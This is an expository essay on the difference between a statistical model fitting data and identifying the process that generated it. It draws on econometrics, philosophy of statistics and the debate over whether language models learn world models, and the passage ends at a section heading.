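# Statistical models and the processes that generated their data: what it means to have learned the true mechanism

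## What separates a model that fits data from one that identifies its source

A statistical model describes data using probability. The data-generating process consists of the causes at work, chance, and the way somebody recorded the results. A model can describe the data very well and still omit this process or get it wrong. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes to get from describing data to identifying the process that produced them. The argument has since spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Some researchers hold that these systems have learned how the world works, and others that they have learned only patterns in the text.

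The definition of the data's source includes how the data were recorded, because recording can create patterns by itself. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mechanic who examines only cars that will not start. Among all cars, dead batteries and broken starters are presumably unrelated. In the mechanic's records they are related, because a car that won't start but has a good battery very probably has a bad starter. An accurate model of those records has to include this relation, even though the battery's condition does not affect the starter.

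### Distributions, models and fit

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and a joint distribution assigns one to every combination of values of several variables. A statistical model is a family of distributions proposed to describe the data, usually with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. Fitting the model means choosing the parameter values that best match the data.

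*Where do statistical models come from?* (Spanos, 2006) strictly separates statistical models from structural models, which draw on a theory of the subject matter. Its example is Kepler's ellipse for the orbit of Mars. Written as a statistical model, the ellipse makes the inverse of the planet's distance from the sun a linear function of the cosine of an angle. Fitted to Kepler's 28 observations of 1609, the line has an intercept of about 0.662 and a slope of about 0.061, and it accounts for 99.9% of the variation. The model makes no reference to gravity. More than sixty years later, Newton's law gave the intercept a meaning in terms of the sun's mass and the gravitational constant, without changing the fitted line.

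Fit is how closely a model's probabilities match the data, including data held back from training. A flexible model can memorize the quirks of its training data and then do badly on new data. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the usual safeguard, which is to fit the model on one part of the data and measure its errors on the rest. This test detects memorization, but because both parts come from the same distribution, it can't detect a model that has the right distribution and the wrong process. Spanos cites the statistician Erich Lehmann to similar effect. Many models can pass a test of fit, while ideally only one describes the mechanism at a given level of detail.

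Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, pointed out that ever larger samples can give an investigator at most exact knowledge of the distribution of the observations, and that statistical inference cannot reach anything the distribution does not imply. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, had already divided the work into two steps, first inferring the joint distribution from the observations and then inferring the equations that describe economic behaviour from that distribution. Better fit helps only with the first step. The second may be possible for some features of a process but not others. A feature is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely.

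### What training a language model rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In training, developers show it real text and adjust it to lower its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability the model assigns to the whole text, so the losses add up to the negative logarithm of that. The average over texts drawn from the data distribution D is the cross-entropy between D and the model M. As Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, set out, it splits into two parts:

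H(D, M) = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

H(D) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. KL(D ‖ M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

A biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of about 0.88 bits per toss. A model that assigns 50% to each side has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and the difference of about 0.12 bits is the divergence. Moving the model's probability of heads toward 70% reduces the divergence but doesn't change the coin's entropy.

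Since H(D) does not depend on the model, minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the divergence. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that this is also equivalent to maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Training therefore directly rewards only a match between distributions. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every text get the same loss, even if they work differently inside. A model might still learn a good deal about the process because doing so helps it predict, but whether strong prediction requires this is disputed.

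The match is hard to measure because nobody knows the entropy of English text, which would have to be subtracted from a model's loss to see how much divergence is left. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) describes a partial check. If the match is good, the entropy per token of the text a model generates should be about equal to the model's loss per token on real text.

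The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train most chatbots further to give honest and helpful replies, which moves them away from the distribution of human text. Liang reviews experiments in which language models replaced human subjects. When asked to predict how people would answer ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has, the models leaned too far toward correct answers. In games about dividing money, their choices were more altruistic than the median person's. Liang thinks the later training is the likely reason.

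### Two processes with one distribution

The difference between a distribution and its source appears with as few as two variables. Suppose two processes each produce pairs of numbers (X, Y).

Process A first draws X from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). It then sets Y = 0.6X + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.64 and is independent of X.

In process B, Y comes first and is standard normal. Then X = 0.6Y + noise, where the noise is of the same kind and is independent of Y.

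Under A, the variance of Y is 0.6² × 1 + 0.64 = 1, so Y is standard normal as well, and its covariance with X is 0.6. The joint density of a pair is the density of x times the density of y given x. Leaving out the constant in front, that is

exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(y − 0.6x)²/1.28) = exp(−(x² − 1.2xy + y²)/1.28)

Process B is process A with x and y swapped. The swap changes neither the right-hand side of the density nor the constant, so the two joint distributions are identical. No sample of pairs, however large, is evidence for one process over the other, and a model trained on the pairs would reach the same minimum loss under either.

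Now suppose someone intervenes on X, which means setting its value from outside the process instead of observing the value it happens to take. They set X to 2. Under A, the second step runs as before, so Y = 0.6 × 2 + noise, which averages 1.2. Under B, the process draws Y before anyone sets X, so Y still averages 0.

| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Y among pairs where X happens to be 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
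| Average Y after setting X to 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Average X after setting Y to 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

In the top row, B gives 1.2 because a high X is a sign of a high Y. If someone sets X by hand, a high X is no longer a sign of a high Y.

Mooij and colleagues give general formulas for reversing any linear process with normal noise, so the reversal doesn't depend on symmetric numbers. Eslami (2026), in *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference*, works through an asymmetric example. The original process is Y = 0.8X plus noise of variance 1, and the reversed process is X = 0.49Y plus noise of variance 0.61, with both values approximate. The two processes again produce the same joint distribution, but setting X changes Y only in the original. This result depends on linearity and normal noise, and under some other assumptions the data can reveal the causal direction.

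Processes A and B are observationally equivalent, meaning that they are different processes that give exactly the same distribution of data. Koopmans and Reiersol defined observational equivalence for what they called structures, each consisting of a distribution for the unobserved quantities and the equations that link them to the observed ones. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of observations, but many structures can generate the same distribution. George Pólya found that two radically different chance mechanisms can yield identical distributions, a result that the statistician Jerzy Neyman, quoted by Spanos, still described as unanticipated in 1976.

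Agreement about interventions is a stricter standard, which *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) defines separately as interventional equivalence. It also shows that if there are no causal loops and the noise terms are independent, two causal models with the same distribution and the same diagram of which variable acts on which will make the same predictions about every intervention. So in the example, the data leave only the direction of one arrow undetermined.

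Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that nothing in the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases indicates whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Liang recounts a hospital case in which a similar gap could have endangered patients. Researchers trained several algorithms to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could stay out of hospital. One algorithm classed patients with a history of asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Sending them home because of the prediction would have denied them the treatment that made it true. The researchers could not rule out similar patterns in their most accurate model, a neural network, so they chose a simpler one that they could inspect.

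### Four senses of "has learned the mechanism"

Suppose somebody has trained a model on data generated by process A. Whether the model "has learned the mechanism" depends on which of four things the phrase means.

*Distribution match* is the weakest standard. It requires the model to give the data the same probabilities as the process does, which here means a joint normal distribution with a covariance of 0.6. A model with the structure of process B meets this standard perfectly.

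*State recovery* requires the model to keep track of the situations the process passes through. For example, suppose process A draws X once, hides it, and then produces a series of Y values from it, each with fresh noise. After n values, the best estimate of X is 0.6 times their sum, divided by 0.64 + 0.36n, and the best prediction of the next Y is 0.6 times that estimate. A network has recovered the state if some quantity inside it rises and falls with the estimate. An enormous lookup table could in principle make the same predictions without containing any such quantity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use a lookup table for tic-tac-toe to argue that perfect accuracy does not require a model of the game. They define a "world model" as a representation of states and deliberately exclude the effects of actions.

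Because of that omission, state recovery differs from *causal recovery*, in which the model gives right answers about interventions. A system could hold the exact values of X and Y in the original example without having any information about which one affects the other. A model that has achieved causal recovery answers 1.2, not 0, for Y when somebody sets X to 2.

In the strongest sense, learning the true mechanism means learning a *transferable law*, a rule of the process that the model applies to new tasks and conditions. If X came from a new population with an average of 5, a model that had learned the rule "Y is 0.6X plus noise" would predict an average Y of 3 without new training. A list of correct answers about interventions in the old population would not be enough to make that prediction. Newton's law is transferable because it applies to any two masses, while Kepler's fitted line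 describes one planet.

Much of the dispute about language models comes from confusing these senses. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng as an example. Ng took Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, as compelling evidence that language models build world models, and concluded that "to some extent, they do understand the world". Researchers had found a representation of the board in the network. This is evidence of state recovery in one game, but Ng's conclusion would require something much closer to causal recovery or a transferable law, over a far larger domain. Ng did qualify his claim by noting that no agreed test of understanding exists.

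Sceptics can make the reverse mistake and conclude that a model learned nothing because it failed to recover the process behind its data. Liang describes a model trained on taxi rides in New York that usually found the shortest route between two points. The street map that researchers reconstructed from its behaviour looked little like the city and contained physically impossible streets. That map is strong evidence against state recovery, but it doesn't show that the model had learned nothing about getting around New York.

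The vocabulary makes it easy to go from saying that a model fits data to saying that it has identified the data's source. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no generally accepted definition of "world model". People use the term for planners that predict the results of actions, for video generators that involve no actions, and for whatever language models represent internally. Li and colleagues report heated conversations in which it was unclear what the participants disagreed about.

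Even when these senses are distinguished, people hold at least five views of what a model can achieve. Some think a model can capture the real process. Others treat models as tools and think there is no true model to find. In the debate over language models, one camp argues that very good prediction requires modelling the process, and another argues that text cannot reveal the process behind it. A fifth view is that a simplified internal copy of the process is enough.

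## The view that a model can capture the real process

Realists about statistical models think that some definite process produced the data and that a model can describe it, at least in part. Hardly any think a good fit is enough, but they differ on what else is needed. The people who developed the main ideas were often more cautious about "the real process" than those who now cite them.

### Fisher's hypothetical population

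A century ago, statisticians mostly summarized data. Karl Pearson, one of the most eminent, would turn measurements into a histogram, calculate four summary numbers, and use them to pick the best-fitting curve from a family he had worked out. *Statistical modeling and inference in the era of Data Science* (Spanos, 2021) contrasts this curve-fitting with the approach that followed.

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, treated the data as a random sample from a "hypothetical infinite population" of everything the same causal conditions would produce if they operated without end. Saying that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on five describes an endless series of throws with the die in its original condition, and does not guarantee the result of any six actual throws. The statistician's job is to work out which population the data came from,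 and a model is a proposed description of that population.

Fisher had no formula for choosing the model's mathematical form. Statisticians relied on experience and on whichever forms they knew how to handle. They then tested the choice by calculating how probable a fit worse than the observed one would be if the sample had come from the proposed population. A very low probability counted against the proposed model. Fisher thought such tests justified the free use of formulas that had no theory behind them.

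*From evidence to understanding* (Hand, 2015), a commentary on Fisher's paper, describes how statistics broadened over the century from summarizing data to shedding light on underlying mechanisms. Fisher's own definition of the population is more modest: an aspect of the effects of the causal conditions, "of whatever nature they may be". Processes A and B, with their opposite causal arrows, have exactly the same population in this sense, so a correct answer to Fisher's question only has to match the distribution.

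### Haavelmo on autonomy

Economists needed to predict what would happen if governments changed something. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to explain why this is difficult. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between throttle position and top speed, which may be all a driver needs. But the relation doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo used the term "autonomous" for relations that still hold when other parts change, such as the laws of thermodynamics and friction.

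Autonomy comes in degrees. A relation is more autonomous when it holds in a larger collection of the structures an economy might realistically have, where a collection's size reflects its importance or credibility. Combining several relations produces what Haavelmo called a confluent relation, which cannot be more autonomous than the relations it combines because it depends on all of them.

His example from banking shows how badly a confluent relation can mislead. There is a "normal" interest rate at which firms borrow exactly what people save. If banks charge less, lending outruns saving and prices rise; if they charge more, prices fall. Suppose also that banks are in the habit of raising their rate whenever lending outruns saving, to protect themselves. With E for the excess of lending over saving, and with invented numbers, the relations are:

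E = −2 × (bank rate − normal rate)

yearly change in prices = E

yearly change in bank rate = 0.5 × E

As long as the habit lasts, prices change exactly twice as fast as the bank rate, and in the same direction. An economist who had only the records would find a perfect relation and might conclude that raising the rate pushes prices up. If the banks then fixed their rate two points above normal, they would end the habit and the relation that depended on it. E would be −4, and prices would start to fall by 4 points a year.

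Haavelmo also explained why past data often look simpler than the theory. A factor can have a large potential influence on an outcome but no factual influence in a particular dataset, because it barely changed during collection. An investigator can then drop the factor without worsening the fit. When the factor does change, the fitted relation no longer holds, and the investigator has discarded the part of the theory that would have explained why.

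No formal procedure picks out the autonomous relations. Two equations can have the same form but differ in autonomy, so choosing between them takes knowledge of how the economy works, and Haavelmo called this choice an art. He didn't think it uncovered a final truth, since any system of relations might follow from a more basic one, and he described economic explanations as "our own artificial inventions" in the search for understanding. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, notes that later economists have read the work in widely different ways. A realist can still take from Haavelmo the workable standard that a model captures a process to the extent that its relations survive changes elsewhere in the system. A model whose relations survive a single change has recovered some causal structure, and one whose relations survive a very wide range of changes is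 close to a transferable law.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas applied the same concern to the large economic models that governments were using. He accepted that these models forecast well over short periods and would probably improve, but argued that this success gave no evidence about their value for comparing policies. Forecasters kept their equations accurate by re-estimating them and adjusting them for recent errors. This practice is sensible for forecasting the next few quarters, but it is also what one would expect if the underlying relations were drifting.

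The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's version, a seller sees the price of her own goods rise and cannot tell at once whether demand for them has grown or whether all prices are rising. She hedges and produces somewhat more. Averaged over many markets, this gives

output = trend + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Let b be 0.5 and suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years, so that everybody expects 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who plots output against inflation finds a dependable relation, which also holds in data held back from the same years. The government then runs inflation at 4% permanently to raise output. Once people expect 4%, the term in brackets averages zero and output returns to trend. The economist's equation, fitted to the earlier data, would have predicted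 a permanent gain of 1%.

The slope b can change too. Lucas derived it as β × τ²/(σ² + τ²). Here τ² is the variance of prices in single markets relative to the general level, σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected, and β measures how readily producers shift supply from one period to another. With β = 1 and equal variances, b is 0.5. If a more erratic policy triples σ², sellers attribute less of any price rise to their own goods, and b falls to 0.25. Lucas expected only β, the autonomous part in Haavelmo's terms, to stay reasonably stable between economies at a similar level of development.

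Lucas summed up the argument as a syllogism. An economic model's equations describe people's best decisions, which depend on the policies they face, so changing the policy changes the equations. The change can be large. In one of his calculations, an investment tax credit had about seven times as much effect if firms expected it to be brief as if they expected it to last.

Lucas's argument assumes that people decide optimally and, for the new outcome to be predictable, that they understand the new policy. Lucas conceded that when a policy changes without announcement, people catch on gradually and nobody can forecast the path. Keynesian economists also questioned how much of the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s the critique explained. None of this affects the logical point that a model can forecast accurately under one policy and give completely wrong answers about another.

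### Statistical and substantive adequacy

To understand why a model fails, it helps to separate two questions that economists tend to confuse, as Spanos and Mayo (2015) do in *Error statistical modeling and inference*. A model is *statistically adequate* if its assumptions about probability hold for the data, so that the data could have come from it. It is *substantively adequate* if it correctly describes the part of the world that produced the data.

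Their example is the capital asset pricing model from finance, in which a share's return above the risk-free rate is proportional to the whole market's return above that rate. The usual test adds a constant to the equation and checks whether it is zero, as the theory implies. With 64 months of returns for Exxon-Mobil, Lai and Xing had estimated the constant at 0.003 with a standard error of 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The slope was clearly positive, and the equation accounted for 43% of the variation. They took this as evidence for the theory.

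Spanos and Mayo tested the assumptions behind those figures. Linearity and constant variance passed. Normality failed, independence between months failed narrowly, and the assumption that the parameters stay the same over time failed badly, because average returns had been drifting. The standard errors were therefore unreliable, and so was the conclusion about the theory, though the theory might still be right.

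They used simulated data to show how much ignoring a trend can distort a regression. The true slope was 0.5, and the true equation accounted for 25% of the variation. When regressions on 50 observations left out the trend, the average slope was 1.97 and the equation appeared to account for 98% of the variation. With 100 observations, a test designed to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it about 97% of the time. Because a wrong model can appear to fit far better than the right one, Spanos holds that excellent fit is neither necessary nor sufficient for statistical adequacy. "Fit" here means the share of variation explained, which is a much looser standard than matching the whole distribution.

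Some tests of substantive adequacy can be done inside a statistically adequate model, as with the check on the constant. Investigators also have to look for missing causes, false causal claims, and background conditions that the theory wrongly treats as fixed. Processes A and B show why tests of statistical adequacy can't replace tests of substantive adequacy. A regression of Y on X and a regression of X on Y both pass all five of the checks that Spanos and Mayo applied to the share returns, whichever process produced the pairs.

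Spanos and Mayo think that when Newton explained Kepler's ellipse, he discovered that an already adequate statistical model described a real mechanism. They don't insist on realism, though, and say their method suits people with any view of what theories are.

### Whether any model is true

The distinction also bears on the statistician George Box's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. Spanos and Mayo hold that a theory can describe the world inexactly even when the statistical model behind it could have generated the data.

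The biostatistician Mark van der Laan went further and called the saying "complete nonsense". Lavine (2015), in *In Response to 'Statistics as a Science, Not an Art'*, objected, using a study of carbon flowing out of forest soil as a counterexample. The region had fuzzy boundaries, and the investigators had not sampled it at random and also wanted to learn about forests elsewhere. Lavine saw no true model or true quantity to estimate, but thought a simple linear relation with soil temperature was clearly worth reporting.

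Van der Laan's reply, printed with the objection, relies on the definition of a statistical model as a set of distributions. Data from any experiment, including observation of nature, have some distribution, and the set of all possible distributions contains it, so a true model always exists. Investigators should narrow the set only with real knowledge. If they assume a straight line for convenience and the true relation is curved, the meaning of the slope depends on the method of estimation. For example, ordinary least squares fits a line with slope 2 to the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which lie on a curve. Weighted least squares gives a slope of about 1 if nearly all the weight is on the first two points, and about 3 if it is on the last two. If the true relation were a line, the choice of weights would affect only the precision of the estimate.

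This is a good argument against careless assumptions, but it gives very little support to the view that a model can capture the real process. A set that contains every distribution is trivially true because it rules none out. Van der Laan also accepts that causal quantities need further, nonstatistical assumptions.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl wants researchers to put those further assumptions first. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, contrasts "data fitting", which looks for the basis of rational decisions in the data alone, with "data interpreting", which uses data as an aid to learning about reality, meaning the processes that generate the data. A model of those processes comes partly from people and shows which data to collect and what an intervention would do. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, data were sparse and came from unreliable sources,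 and people had to act on them quickly with the help of prior models of how epidemics spread.

Pearl grants that evolution may have got from raw experience to human intelligence without any such model. He objects that this route is far too slow, and that its results would still have to take a form that can answer causal questions. This is an argument about research strategy, and it doesn't prove that a system trained only to fit data could never arrive at a causal model.

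Realists also disagree among themselves. Spanos complains that causal modellers who follow Pearl add random errors to their equations and judge the result by fit, as curve-fitters do, without first checking that the statistical assumptions hold.

### Freedman's objection and the reply

Social scientists have drawn causal conclusions from regressions at least since 1899, when Yule published a study of the causes of pauperism. The statistician David Freedman reviewed this work in *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather* (1991) and took "a rather negative view" because he thought most of it failed in practice. He argued that technique can seldom make up for poor design, irrelevant data, or a failure to test predictions in a variety of settings.

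The essays in Freedman (2009), *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*, give the reasons. A researcher has to decide which variables enter the equation, what form it takes and how the errors behave, and neither the data nor earlier science usually settles these choices. Freedman argued that a regression yields causal conclusions only if causal assumptions are built into it first. He also criticized claims that algorithms can discover causes from data without knowledge of the subject, and wrote that advocates of these algorithms had no real successes to report.

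Freedman also criticized the tests that realists rely on. No test of whether observations are independent can have useful power against every possible form of dependence. For any such test, one can find two quite different sequences of data that pass it. If a process tosses a coin to decide which of the two to produce, the observations are thoroughly dependent, because each value helps predict all the rest, but they pass the test every time. He concluded that data cannot validate the basic assumptions of regression.

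Realists can answer that nobody tests against every conceivable alternative. Tests do have power against particular ones, such as a trend or a link between neighbouring months, both of which turned up in the Exxon-Mobil regression. Spanos and Mayo would add that many regressions are bad because no one checked them at all; by their account, dozens of business students "confirm" the asset pricing model every week with the same faulty method. This is a fair defence of testing as a way to catch errors, but Freedman's conclusion still holds for errors that nobody thought to look for. Tests of statistical adequacy also don't address the direction of causation.

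For causal claims, the better reply is research design, and Freedman agreed. His example of good work was the physician John Snow's investigation of cholera in London in the 1850s. Rival companies supplied water to homes in the same districts of South London, one of them from a cleaner stretch of the Thames, and Snow worked hard to find out which company supplied which homes. Freedman's editors describe the arrangement as nearly equivalent to a randomized experiment. In *From association to causation*, Freedman credits Snow with showing, from several converging lines of evidence, that cholera is a waterborne infectious disease.

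Freedman believed that investigators can find real mechanisms, even without running an experiment. His editors report that he found dozens of such cases convincing, but not hundreds. He denied that fitting an equation to whatever data happen to be available is enough. Haavelmo had likewise asked for more than a fitted equation in 1944, when he wrote that every theory should come with a design of experiments.

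## The view that models are tools and there is no true one to find

Many statisticians treat a model as a tool and judge it by how well it works. Most of them accept that no model simple enough to use is exactly true. A much smaller group denies that data have a true probability distribution at all, in which case a model's distribution has nothing to match. The claim that all usable models are inexact does not support this denial, just as errors in every map of a city would not suggest that the city has no definite layout.

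### Useful models that are false

Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, illustrated his saying that all models are wrong but some are useful with the gas law PV = RT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a close approximation, and its form is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box said such a model is not true if "truth" means the whole truth, but he saw no need to ask the question. He cared whether the model was illuminating and useful.

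Box thought that an investigator who kept adding detail to get closer to the truth would never finish. The errors might have more extreme values than the model allows, be lopsided, or depend on earlier errors, and each correction leads to another. Adding parameters also increases the average variance of the fitted values, which is pσ²/n for a model with p parameters, n observations and noise variance σ². With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.02 for two parameters and 0.5 for fifty.

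Some false assumptions cause much larger errors than others. In a simulation, Box drew 1,000 pairs of small samples from populations with equal means and applied the standard t-test for a difference, which should give about 50 false alarms. The test assumes normal data, but highly skewed data gave 47 false alarms, so violating that assumption made little difference. The test also assumes independent observations. When neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.4, the false alarms rose to 105, and when the correlation was −0.4, they fell to 3.

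Christopher Tong joined the exchange between Lavine and van der Laan, who had warned that building a spacecraft on simplifying assumptions would kill the astronauts. Tong replied that engineers keep spacecraft from tumbling by using Newton's mechanics, which relativity and quantum theory have shown to be wrong. Van der Laan answered that biostatisticians don't typically have models anywhere near that accurate.

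Box did not reject mechanisms. The gas law is illuminating because it gets something right about molecules. Box also warned that a model can pass every check on its errors and still be incomplete, because what looks like noise may be the effect of an unrecognized input.

### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns input variables x into responses y. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture assume that an equation with random noise describes the inside of the box, estimate its parameters, and check the fit. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts y well on data held back from training. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2%, including himself, to the algorithmic one.

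His main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, not nature's. They apply to nature only if the model resembles it, and he thought the usual checks were too weak to establish that. In a simulation with seven dimensions, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely nonlinear. Different models can also fit the same data almost equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations may fit within 1% of the best one but differ in which variables appear to matter.

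Breiman's medical example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that everybody would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard equation for yes-or-no outcomes, lowered this to 17.4%, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the most important. But a regression that used only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, higher than that of predicting that everybody would survive. Breiman then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the patient. Its error rate was 12.3%, and it identified variables 12 and 17 as the most important.

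Breiman concluded that more accurate prediction is associated with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. So he, too, believed there was a mechanism, but he objected to assuming its form in advance.

The example only partly supports him. Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. The forest showed where the predictive information was, but a doctor couldn't tell from it whether changing either variable would save anyone. In a published comment, the statistician Brad Efron asked in what sense such variables are "important", and Breiman admitted that the term had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

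Twenty years later, Robert Kass, another statistician, looked back on the dispute in *The Two Cultures*. He thought Breiman was right about the benefits of the new methods but wrong to fault statistical models for not representing well-established mechanisms, a standard such models could never meet.

### What a wrong model estimates

If the model is wrong, its parameters can't be estimates of the true ones. The econometrician Halbert White worked out in 1982 what they are estimates of. Suppose the data come from a distribution D, and an investigator uses maximum likelihood to fit a family of distributions M(θ), where θ stands for the parameters. Under fairly general conditions, as the data accumulate, the estimate settles on the value of θ that minimizes

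KL(D ‖ M(θ))

Training a language model reduces this same divergence. If the family contains D, the minimum is zero and the estimate converges to D. Otherwise it converges to the member of the family closest to D.

The resulting number is well defined, but it depends on which values of the predictor the investigator sampled as well as on the law connecting the variables, as van der Laan's case of a line fitted to a curve showed. Suppose y is x² plus normal noise of constant variance, and someone fits a straight line to data with x values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The closest line predicts about 1.8 at x = 2, where the true average is 4. Such an estimate can describe one body of data very well, but it is not a law that applies to data collected over other values.

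White also showed that the usual formula for the standard error fails when the model is wrong, and supplied one that still works. Freedman argued that the correction hardly matters if the model is nearly right, and that if the model is badly wrong, the correction gives an accurate margin of error for a number that may mean nothing. This is a strong objection to reading the slope as a cause, but a weaker one to using the line only to predict y over the same range, where the closest line is still the best available.

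### When the false model predicts better

Sometimes an investigator who knows the true form of the model should still use a false one. Suppose y depends on two uncorrelated predictors, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The second has a coefficient of 0.1, and the noise variance is 1. Dropping the second predictor adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the average squared prediction error. Keeping it means estimating its coefficient from n observations, which adds about 1/n, in line with Box's formula. The false model therefore predicts better on average when n is below about 100.

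With 50 observations, estimating the second predictor's coefficient adds 0.02 to the prediction error and omitting the predictor adds 0.01, so the smaller, false model predicts better. At 100 observations the two models tie, and at 1,000 the true model's error is lower by 0.009. But if the second predictor is a real cause, the smaller model is wrong about interventions at every sample size. Raising that predictor by 5 units would raise y by 0.5 on average, and the smaller model has no term for this effect.

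Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no selection rule can choose the false model when data are scarce, find the true one when they are plentiful, and predict as well as possible throughout. A selection rule is *consistent* if, when the true model is among the candidates, the probability of choosing it approaches 1 as the data grow. A rule predicts at the *optimal worst-case rate* if its largest error, over all possible coefficient values, shrinks as fast as any method's could. Yang showed that a consistent rule cannot predict at that rate.

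The example with two predictors shows why. If the second predictor's coefficient is exactly zero, the probability that a consistent rule leaves it out must approach one as the sample grows. The evidence needed to include the predictor must therefore get stronger as well. A widely used consistent rule, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), includes it only if its estimated coefficient is more than √(ln n) standard errors from zero. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.01 and the threshold is about three standard errors, so BIC will usually leave out a predictor whose true coefficient is 0.02. Omitting it adds 0.0004 to the mean squared error, four times the 0.0001 that estimating it would add. With a million observations, the threshold is about 3.7 standard errors, so BIC will usually omit a coefficient of 0.003, which adds nine times as much error as estimating it. This ratio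 can grow without limit as the number of observations increases.

A rival rule, the Akaike information criterion, keeps its threshold at about 1.4 standard errors. It achieves the optimal rate but includes a completely irrelevant predictor about 16% of the time, no matter how much data there is.

Yang's theorem is about the worst case at each sample size. For any fixed nonzero coefficient, BIC eventually includes the predictor and the disadvantage disappears. The conflict is therefore greatest for effects that are real but barely detectable, and a complicated process may have many of them.

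Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) divides the expected squared error of a prediction into the noise variance, the squared bias from having the wrong model, and the variance from estimating the model's parameters. A researcher who wants to explain tries to make the bias small, so that the model represents the theory as accurately as possible, while one who wants to predict tries to minimize bias and variance together and may accept a less accurate theory to reduce the variance. Doing so is most useful when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak, or the predictors are strongly correlated. Shmueli thought researchers in many fields wrongly assumed that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well.

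Knowledge of the process can also improve prediction by reducing the number of parameters to estimate. Box described an investigator who wants to predict the output of a stirred mixing tank from the concentration of what flows into it. Without a theory, the investigator might give separate coefficients to the current input and each of the last twenty, for a total of 21 parameters. According to a simple theory of mixing, the influence of past inputs fades by a constant proportion at each step, so two parameters are enough. If the theory is approximately right, the variance that estimating the parameters adds to the predictions falls by about 90%.

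### Cox on changed conditions

In the examples so far, the new data come from the same source as the old. In his published reply to Breiman, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box may be the better choice in such cases and mentioned short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood warnings. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions. Cox asked how the epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop in the United Kingdom, and what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Without some understanding of the underlying process, he wrote, such predictions become "more and more tentative".

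This is close to Haavelmo's point about autonomy. Breiman responded to the passage with "I agree," but limited his agreement to cases where there are too few data to base predictions on and somebody has to decide on a policy anyway. When another commentator noted that conditions change, Breiman answered that the modeller should gather data in the new context and use them to update the model. This advice is sensible for a bank whose customers are gradually changing, but it doesn't help with the question about X-rays, because nobody has data from a country that has not yet made the cut.

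Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, share Cox's concern. They suspect that Breiman, in judging models by their accuracy on held-back data, silently assumed that those data come from the population the predictions are for. They would have investigators list every population that might have produced the training data and every population the predictions might apply to, then work out how a method performs across all of them. One way to choose a method is to calculate how far each one could fall short of the best possible choice in any of these situations, and take the one whose greatest shortfall is smallest. The investigator must then consider that the future may differ from the past. But someone still has to decide which populations are possible, which is hard without some knowledge of the process that generates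 the data.

Cox thought that even a hypothesis about a process could be worth having without being true. He referred to cases in biology where a hypothesized process led to important progress and later turned out to be quite false.

### Whether data have a true distribution

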